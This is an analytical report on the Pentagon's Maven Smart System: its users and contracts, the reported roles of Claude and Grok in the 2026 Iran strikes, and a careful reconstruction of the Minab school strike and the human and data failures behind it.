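The most detailed examples of AI agents in Maven concern transport. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor during the Iran war. The command's chief data and AI officer told DefenseScoop that they built about 33 applications in two weeks, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of the interview, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). One tool collected State Department cables and summarized those that might affect bases or permission to fly over a country. Another used Maven's data on aircraft and cargo to summarize the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds. The official said four or five people used to spend hours on this summary.

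The team used AI Hivemind, a Palantir product that coordinates agents. Both summarizing tools belong at step 1 of the scale, far from a strike, but they could still cause harm indirectly. For instance, if the cable tool missed a message withdrawing overflight permission, planners might send a tanker aircraft on a route it could not use. Nobody has independently verified the time savings, but the official said that only about half of the tools were still in use. That makes the account more believable, since someone only promoting the tools would probably have left that out.

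### What the speed claims measure

The best-known claim about Maven, that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000, comes from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps. She compared the corps with the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US campaign in Iraq that began in 2003. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps matched its performance with roughly 20 people, compared with the cell's more than 2,000.

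Probasco was comparing efficiency. Her study does not report how many targets each cell handled per hour, how long each target took or what share of targets were wrong. It explains how the military and its contractors built Maven and deliberately leaves out operational details. It was never meant to test the system. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project. The corps was a research partner and shared data from the system, which gave the team unusual access but makes the study less independent than an outside evaluation.

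The corps was also practising against targets on a range, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war. Engineers from the software companies worked beside the soldiers during the exercises, and it is unclear from the study whether the count of 20 includes them. Even if the comparison is fair, some of the 2,000 may have been able to object to a bad target.

Army leaders want to go further and hope that units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally and one person made each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, without breaks. That might be enough time to reject an obvious false detection, such as a haystack labelled as a tank, but it seems too short to read a target folder. Probasco does not report that any unit has achieved this rate.

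Other figures measure shorter parts of the process. In an early exercise, an algorithm identified an inflatable tank in commercial satellite imagery and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. Brigadier General John Cogbill told Army Times that the transfer took 743 minutes and that later versions could do it in under a minute. This is a real improvement in communication, but transfer time doesn't measure whether the target is correct. Armies use inflatable tanks as decoys, so the same detection would have been a mistake in a war. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the geospatial agency, said that Maven had cut one targeting cell's timeline from hours to minutes during an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025).

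An anonymous official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is the only prominent figure that separates out the contribution of language models, and it is also the least documented. CSIS repeats the claim from Manson's book but gives no baseline, test or definition of "targeting speed" that would let anyone check it. The official also has an interest in the result, because the agency produces Maven's computer-vision models.

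If speed means the time needed for each target, a fivefold gain would cut a 50-minute process to 10 minutes. Even a language model that worked instantly could do that only by taking over work that had filled at least 40 of the original 50 minutes. This is possible where analysts spend most of their time reading reports, but much less likely where they spend it waiting for an aircraft or a commander. Hvylya reports a rise from 100 to 5,000 targets a day. That is exactly a fiftyfold increase, so it is probably the same tenfold and fivefold claim multiplied out rather than separate evidence.

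None of these figures measures accuracy. Judging accuracy would require knowing how often the software mislabelled or missed an object, how many of these errors reviewers caught, and how many approved targets later turned out to be invalid. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no measurement to support this. The military may well have some of the data, since the project hired the company MORSE to set up continuous testing.

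Probasco does provide some evidence that accuracy varied. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. This suggests that experienced users do not simply accept what the software shows them. But these users could check a detection by comparing the box on an image with the vehicle inside it. Someone checking a language model's summary of forty reports has to go back to the reports, which takes most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

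Approving targets faster produces more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If 2 percent of approved targets are wrong, a cell that approves 50 targets a day makes one mistake a day, and a cell that approves 1,000 makes 20. The error rate itself could also rise if the software leaves reviewers less time for each target. Hvylya quotes Cogbill, by then at Central Command, as saying that "Shortening kill chains is universally good," which would be true if the software cut only delays and not review time.

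### Contracts, users and program status

The Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the contract extended the Maven Smart System from a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands and the Joint Staff. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The ceiling is the most the government may order, so it does not show how much Palantir has received. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes a combined $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a second battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network.

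The number of users has grown quickly, but published figures mix official counts with estimates. The latest official counts come from James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

| Date | Users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Thousands planned | Contract announcement, reported by Albon |
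| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Reported figure, cited by CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol, reported by Harper |
| About May 2026 | Roughly 80,000 | CSIS extrapolation |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | Mazol, reported by Harper |

CSIS estimated 80,000 users by taking the May 2025 figure and assuming, as Palantir claims, that the number doubles every six months. The official counts suggest that this estimate was slightly high. Mazol linked the rise from 50,000 to over 100,000 users to the war with Iran, but by the official counts that doubling took about eight months, longer than the six months Palantir claimed for the period before the war. The war may have changed how intensively people used Maven more than how quickly new users joined.

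A March 9, 2026 memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. The memo also moved administration and oversight from the geospatial agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office and put the Army in charge of the contracts. Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. The status would also give the system a dedicated budget line, which makes it much harder to cancel.

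Probasco told DefenseScoop that the designation mattered mainly as a signal to the armed services to take responsibility for training and maintenance. Maven had no formalized training, she said, because it was not a program of record. That gap is striking because the system has tens of thousands of users and its safety depends on people noticing its mistakes. She also worried that the new status could stifle the informal way of working that had made Maven successful. The former senior official was concerned that if Maven became the military's main command platform, the Pentagon could be locked into Palantir's software for a decade.

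It is unclear whether the change has taken effect. On September 22, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described it as something the Pentagon had been told to complete, and officials do not appear to have announced its completion since. The memo also allowed them to adjust the timetable if the transition threatened to disrupt the system. In November Congress had still not passed a fiscal 2027 defense budget, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. So the dedicated funding had probably not begun, even if the Pentagon finished the paperwork on time.

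In August 2025, before the new status, the Marine Corps bought a licence that gave named commands unlimited access on the secret network, according to its *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*. A new licence, in force since October 1, 2026, extends access to other networks and adds the reserves. An anonymous source told DefenseScoop that the new licence covers unclassified, secret and top-secret versions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. The Marine Corps has not disclosed the price.

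Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August 2026 training summit, when the Marine Corps' own licence still covered only the secret network. The new licence could greatly increase the number of accounts without adding many active users. Not all Marine users work on targeting. The Corps has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports, the regular updates that units send to their headquarters, with a Maven application.

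### NATO's version

NATO completed its purchase of a separate version, MSS NATO, in March 2025. Its announcement listed large language models among the AI applications that would support intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions, according to Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (2026). This confirms that language models are part of the product, but not which of the four tasks they perform.

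A year later the system was running at NATO's top military headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands, and the joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, was about to receive it. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, said in March 2026 that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". NATO declared the system fully technically capable on June 22, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). The declaration means that the system is ready to use, but does not show how well staff use it or how often its output is right.

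The Next Web reported that neither NATO nor Palantir had disclosed the price of their contract, while Euronews put it at 480 million euros. The American contract of 2024 was worth up to 480 million dollars, so Euronews may have confused the two.

European governments have been more concerned about dependence on an American supplier than about the accuracy of the software. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's UK and European business, said in October 2026 that neither the company nor the US government could switch the system off remotely. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command ruled out a purchase in April because he found it unthinkable that a private company's employees would have access to a national military database, as TVN24 reported in *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Mosley replied that customers decide whether Palantir's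 staff take part, and that any who do must be citizens of the customer's country with the necessary security clearance.

Unlike Germany, Poland chose Maven. Its defence ministry intends to use the system to support command decisions, including targeting and logistics, while the Polish armed forces keep control of the data, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. The contract is worth $300 million and will bring the software into every branch of the Polish military, Udinmwen reported in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (2026).

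## Maven and Claude in the opening days of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, in a campaign that the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with its developer, Anthropic. Central Command used it in the strikes anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the columnist Parmy Olson quotes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). Officials have given figures for the strikes but few details about Claude's role, and most descriptions of that role come from anonymous sources.

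### How many targets, and who counted them

The day after the war began, Central Command said its forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, including Revolutionary Guard headquarters, missile sites, air defences, ships and submarines, according to Defense One (2026), which cited the command's fact sheets. A few days later Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said its forces had hit nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in under 100 hours, Israel National News reported. He said the force included more than 50,000 troops, 200 fighter aircraft, two aircraft carriers and bombers. A force of that size could have hit many targets with older planning software, provided it had a target list.

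The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, an article for the Arms Control Association. US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, another 1,000 over the next three days, and about 11,000 over the following 34. These totals imply that the daily rate fell to roughly 330 after the first day and stayed close to that.

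The figures are rounded, and a "target" may be a whole base in one count and a single building in another. But the pattern fits a campaign in which planners prepared a long list and struck as much of it as they could on the first day. If the pace had depended on how quickly the software found new targets, the first day would probably not have been the busiest, although a shortage of aircraft or munitions could also have slowed the later strikes.

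Sources also disagree about how much of the first day's scale was new. CSIS writes that Maven helped the military strike ten times as many targets as was possible before the system existed, but does not explain what the earlier limit was. Cooper made a much more modest comparison, describing the effort as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If he meant the number of targets, the military had already struck about half as many in 2003, 14 years before Project Maven began.

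### A court filing about gas turbines

Two later figures, 2,000 targets in 96 hours and six million pages of text a day, come from a sworn declaration by Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. In his October report on the Marine Corps, Terrill attributed both figures to officials and linked to his June article in Military Times, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which quotes the declaration.

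Stanley made the declaration for a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres in Mississippi, where it runs the language model Grok. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and attached Stanley's declaration as evidence that the military needs Grok.

Stanley wrote that "MSS [Maven Smart System] frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces" to deploy more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to The Debrief's *Musk's AI Chatbot Helped U.S. Forces Fire Missiles*. He gave this as an example of how the Pentagon uses the Grok Gov Model, its version of Grok, and credited that model with the increased efficiency. His account suggests that Grok was running in Maven at the time and took part in the strikes, but he did not explicitly say so.

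Others made the claim stronger. In the memorandum supporting the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), government lawyers wrote that Grok, through Maven, had "enabled" the strikes. The Debrief reported that the chatbot had fired the missiles, which nothing in the declaration supports. In an October report, Terrill left Grok out but wrote that officials used Maven to "identify and bomb" the targets, while Stanley's sentence mentions only the bombing.

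In October xAI told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) notes that the company's brief does not name the conflict and supports the claim by citing declarations from the lower court. The brief therefore adds little independent evidence.

Two sources give good reason to doubt that Grok had much of a role in the first 96 hours. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, published in March, describes Claude as the only large-scale AI system that had so far operated on the Pentagon's classified systems. CSIS says that Anthropic had powered Maven's language functions "to date", and quotes Emil Michael as saying the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Stanley gave his account under oath, which counts in its favour, but he gave it to protect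 Grok's electricity supply. The simplest explanation is that Claude ran most of these workflows in early March and that Grok had taken on some of them by June.

The figure of six million pages is converted from a count of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. According to Military Times, Stanley said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. He equated them to 1.5 billion words or "up to 6 million pages", which works out at 250 words a page. Terrill's later summary left open whether all of this text passed through a language model, but a count in tokens almost certainly means that it did.

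The six million pages probably include many repeats, because a language model usually has to process the earlier conversation and any attached documents again each time a user sends a follow-up question. If ten analysts ask about the same 30-page report, they add at least 300 pages to the total. CSIS estimated that there were roughly 80,000 users at about that time, which works out to 75 pages per person per day, though many of them may not have access to the top-secret network. The figure is also for June and covers readiness and recruitment as well as targeting, so it is weak evidence about the first four days of the war.

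### Competing accounts of Claude's work

The most far-reaching account appeared in the Washington Post in early March. Three people familiar with the system told the newspaper that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to provide real-time targeting and prioritize targets, according to a reprint in The News, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Two of them said that during planning, "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to a passage reproduced on the link blog skybrian-links. It is unclear from this wording which of these tasks Claude performed and which Maven's other software performed.

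Klare describes a similar function in more detail. He writes that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank the entries by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. He does not name a source for this part of his account. Olson quotes an even broader description from The Wall Street Journal, which covers "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

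The BBC's sources gave a more limited description in October. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, they said Maven data went to Claude and other large language models, which helped analysts identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for their superiors. Their mention of other models suggests they were describing the months since March as well as the opening days.

Two other accounts give Claude a less direct role in choosing targets. A source directly familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that its main task was to sift intelligence reports, summarize them and find relevant information faster than a human analyst could, while people continued to direct the targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on that makes no direct targeting recommendations. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of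 The Economist, it says Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules and makes them easier for operators to use. It adds that Maven could combine data and assess damage before it had any language model.

Cooper, the most senior official to have described the tools on the record, was also the least specific. In a video briefing on March 11, he said "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped his staff sift through vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could make better decisions faster. In his account, people made the decisions. He did not name Claude.

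| Account | Basis | What the model reportedly did | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, March | Anonymous sources | Suggested and ranked targets, as part of Maven | 3 |
| Klare, May | No source named | Produced and ranked target lists | 3 |
| Wall Street Journal, March, quoted by Olson | Press report | Assessed intelligence, identified targets, simulated battles | 1 to 3; 4 if the simulations compared courses of action |
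| BBC, October, relayed by TVN24 | Anonymous sources | Helped identify targets and write one-page reports | 1, and 2 or 3 |
| CBS News, March | Anonymous source | Sifted and summarized reports | 1, possibly 2 |
| Defense One, March | Analysis drawing on Joshi | Linked modules and simplified the operator's work | 2 |
| Cooper, March | Official statement | Sifted data, with no model named | 1 or 2 |

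Some of these accounts may describe the same event from different points of view. Suppose an officer asks Maven which coastal missile sites could threaten a carrier. Claude turns the question into a database query, and the database returns 300 sites with coordinates that analysts entered months earlier. Maven then sorts them by range. Someone watching the screen could fairly say that Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations, and an engineer could as fairly describe Claude as only the interface.

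Alternatively, Claude may have read a new batch of intercepted messages and proposed a building that nobody had listed. That would be a much more significant use, because a mistaken inference by the model could then have started the development of a target. The Post's sources do not say which happened. The BBC's sources describe analysts passing satellite and drone data to the models, which suggests the second, but "helped identify" could mean anything from summarizing a file to naming a site.

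### Did Claude pick 1,000 targets?

Within a week of the first strikes, public accounts had begun to merge separate facts. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), issued to journalists on March 5, said that Claude had helped the military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Post attributed hundreds of suggestions during planning to Maven and Claude together, while the figure of more than 1,000 is a count of strikes, so these reports don't show that Claude picked 1,000 targets. Nobody has published how many of the suggestions commanders approved, or how many of the first day's targets began as suggestions from software.

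The military can generate far more proposed targets than it strikes. In an analysis for the Lieber Institute at West Point, quoted by The Debrief, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett wrote that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate it would generate 24,000 a day, or about 24 for every target struck on February 28. If the figure is right, most of these must have been raw candidates or repeats. The Army also hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour, so someone may have confused the two figures.

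In March the retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. The White House's later total averages about 340 strikes a day over the first 38 days. Either Montgomery was thinking of the busiest days, or the military struck a smaller share of the potential targets than he believed.

Much of the target list also predated the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the campaign "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against this set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Combatant commands keep peacetime folders on targets such as headquarters and fixed air-defence sites.

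Claude could still have contributed to the older list. In November 2024, about 15 months before the first strikes, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, so analysts may have used it to summarize the reports in some of these folders. Staff also needed fresh positions for ships and mobile launchers, even those that already had folders, because they move. Maven's computer vision, which is separate from Claude, is the more obvious tool for that job.

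There is good evidence that Central Command had Claude available inside Maven and used it in the campaign, and that analysts used it at least to read and summarize intelligence. Two anonymous sources make it plausible that Claude also helped produce or rank a list of hundreds of candidate targets before the war. There is no evidence for the claim that Claude picked 1,000 targets.

### Claims about planning time

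One of the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude were turning "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". This could describe what followed the opening strikes, when staff had to choose new targets to replace those already hit and react as Iranian units moved, but not the opening strikes themselves if Caine was right that they took months or years to plan.

According to Defense One, Cooper said that AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. That claim is credible for searching thousands of reports, but not for the review and approval that follow. Montgomery, whose estimate covers more of the process, told CBS News that the turnaround for the next strike could be under four hours, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days.

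Comparing four hours with the 72 to 96 hours that air planners normally work ahead is misleading, because the longer period covers a full day's missions. A follow-up strike on one site is closer to dynamic targeting, which could already take only minutes before Maven had a language model. The military has not published a comparison of the same planning task with and without Claude, and all of these estimates come from people describing the system rather than measuring it.

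Defense One argues that targeting in Iran moved faster than staff could verify it, and cites the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war.

### The capture of Maduro

US forces had reportedly used Claude before the Iran war, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon had deployed Claude in the operation. According to Defense One's summary of press reports, Pentagon leaders planned the mission with Anthropic's tools.

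Maven's involvement is less certain. Anews' *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (2026) attributes the claim that Maven was used in the raid to the Washington Post. CSIS, which misdates the raid to February, says only that Claude ran through an unspecified Palantir system. Palantir sells AIP separately from Maven, so planners could have used Claude without Maven.

None of these accounts describes a task that Claude performed. It might have summarized reports on Maduro's movements, translated intercepted Spanish, or helped compare routes into the city, and each task would belong at a different point on the scale. A capture raid also follows the targeting cycle differently from an air strike, because its purpose is to take someone alive. The Maduro reports are still evidence that the military was willing to use Claude in a live operation before the war with Iran.

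## The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The most detailed account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried in September. It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and who blame a series of smaller failures rather than one decision. Some of these failures involve Maven, and others began before the military had it.

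### The strike and the dead

The missiles almost certainly went where their crews aimed them, so the mistake was in the choice of building. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided munitions, not stray weapons, hit the site. An NPR analysis of satellite images, published by Michigan Public (2026), found that strikes had also hit half a dozen other buildings in the adjoining Revolutionary Guard compound. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. This contradicts President Trump's suggestion on March 9 that Iran might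 have Tomahawks.

Published death tolls range from more than 150 to 182, and much of the difference seems to come from whether 168 counts all the dead or only the students. Iranian authorities first reported 175 dead, including 168 schoolgirls, and 95 injured, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 168 students and 14 teachers, a total of 182. But *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* later cited the Fars news agency's figure of 168 dead, about 120 of them students. Early reports may have mistaken the total for the number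 of students.

Bloomberg reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same figure for total deaths, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The conflict monitor Airwars spent months compiling the names and ages of the dead from open sources, so its record is the easiest to check. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

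### The investigations

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, officials told Bloomberg. By early March, a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion. People briefed on the inquiry told the New York Times that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News. Central Command declined to comment on the findings, and the government has not publicly accepted blame, although ARY News wrote that the Pentagon had "accepted responsibility".

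The full investigation began in March and was in its final stages by June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). CNN then reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon had not released it by September 21 and does not appear to have done so since. Most public information about the handling of the target therefore comes from people describing the unreleased report.

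The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's findings are not binding. According to Zee News, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

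### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation, and its building had once been inside the perimeter. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg reports that builders appear to have finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters also found that the school had been online for years, with dozens of photos of the children, according to Aaj News' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* (2026).

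American analysts had classified the site as military years earlier. In 2019 one of them noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database, MIDB. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, says that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Because the site still had its old classification, the no-strike list did not protect the school.

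The New York Times found that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But images that old at the time of the strike would date from about 2019, when the walls and pitch were already there. Perhaps officials had examined the images some years before the war, or the images were older than reported. If they were from 2019, they probably showed a school that nobody recognized, and newer pictures alone might not have prevented the strike.

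In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists, which includes assessing how each target fits the operation's objectives, had taken staff hours in past conflicts. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced much of this work to several minutes.

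The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says the collapse of diplomatic talks left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. If they had five days, a single board working around the clock would have had about seven minutes for each target. The five days are an assumption, but a few days more or fewer would still leave only minutes for each.

This is consistent with General Caine's statement that the campaign followed months or years of planning, because the final checks on an old target may still be rushed. NDTV reports that Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's general counsel's office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as haste in active combat. The United States chose when to begin the war, so it could have taken longer to check the list.

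The Pentagon had also dismantled most of its units for reducing civilian harm, which map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. The Biden administration had built up these units after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut staff across a number of them by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from 10 people to one.

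No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the teams in planning. Their reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory. It is unclear whether a review would have exposed the error, but a team that maps civilian life around a target would have had a reason to look beyond the target's file.

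### Several reviews of one record

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders all handled the proposed target. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the target's classification as military remained high throughout. But an additional review makes a strike safer only if it can catch errors that earlier reviews missed.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 sites are on a target list by mistake, and each of two checks misses 10 percent of such mistakes. If the checks are independent, the first misses 100 sites and the second misses 10 of those, leaving 1 percent of the original errors. If both checks rely on the same faulty source, the second may miss the same 100 sites as the first, leaving 10 percent. If the second check misses half of what got past the first, 50 sites remain.

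A mistake in the shared record can be even harder to catch. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Revolutionary Guard facility may correctly conclude that the law permits attacking such a facility. Five more lawyers with the same file could reach the same conclusion without catching the error, and their agreement might make the commander more confident.

The checks that might have applied at Minab drew on different information:

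| Check | Information it would draw on | What happened at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the target record | The existing file and imagery | Staff reviewed the site several times but left the classification unchanged |
| Legal and command review | Mostly the target's file | Confidence in the wrong classification stayed high |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | The intelligence behind the file | Unclear whether Central Command requested it |
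| Computer comparison of satellite images | New and old images of the site | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Civilian-harm review | A separate study of the surrounding area | Did not take place |
| Search of public sources | The school's website and business listings | Analysts missed the school or did not add it to the database |

The later checks in the table were more likely to expose the error because they drew on information outside the target's file. The Decoder reports that vetting was optional, although a former senior intelligence official said skipping it for first-day strikes would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Even without the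 February deadline, the military may not have had enough specialists to check every old record properly.

### Maven's part in the error

Many people suspected AI within days of the strike. On March 12 more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI, and Maven in particular, had played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. Six days later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor, reported that the error was human. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite images to build target lists ahead of possible wars.

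Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the current process allows. A closer look at satellite images, or an internet search, could have revealed the school. He also reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list before the war. Reviewers normally recheck such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but without comparing old and new images they had little reason to doubt the classification.

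His account of where the error began is convincing. The classification was out of date by about 2017, the year Project Maven started and long before it used language models. But the claim that AI would have caught the error assumes that someone had given the software current images or public records and told it to look for contradictions. There is no public evidence that Maven issued a warning about Minab.

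The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which helps explain why nobody caught the error later. It is unclear why they expected this, but one plausible reason is the lack of formal training that Probasco described. The display may also have encouraged the belief, since software that puts many sources on one map can look as though it has checked them against each other.

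The two accounts are compatible. People created the incorrect record and failed to correct it, and others later assumed that software was checking it. Maven may also have contributed by shortening the work on the target list, which left staff less time to notice the error. None of this means that the software chose to attack a school on its own.

There is much less evidence about Claude. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to early reports, a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. Albergotti describes Claude's work in Maven as scanning and summarizing documents. Neither describes anything a language model did with the Minab record. If Claude did summarize the file, it would probably have repeated the wrong classification, because the analyst's 2019 note was in another system. Recommending the site for the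 first day corresponds to step 3 of the scale, but staff or a ranking algorithm could have done that without a language model.

Palantir told Bloomberg that the data in Maven, and the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence, were not its responsibility, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but added that users of such tools often develop an understanding of them that differs from the contract.

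On October 11, an interviewer asked Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, about regulating AI. Speaking generally about liability, he said that a defective car is the carmaker's problem, but that if the owner drives it into a neighbour's house, that is the owner's problem, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Minab is closer to the case of a driver who wrongly believes that the car will brake by itself. Responsibility then depends partly on what the maker told the driver, and the public does not know what Palantir told Central Command's staff about Maven's ability to catch bad data. Palantir was well placed to notice the misunderstanding because some of its employees, former senior military officials, work at the command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running.

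### The checks Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added checks to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They look for anything that would disqualify the target, and for inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the checks had already caught some anomalies. It is unclear how many there were or whether any involved a school or another protected site. The checks may use AIP agents, although conventional software could do some of this work.

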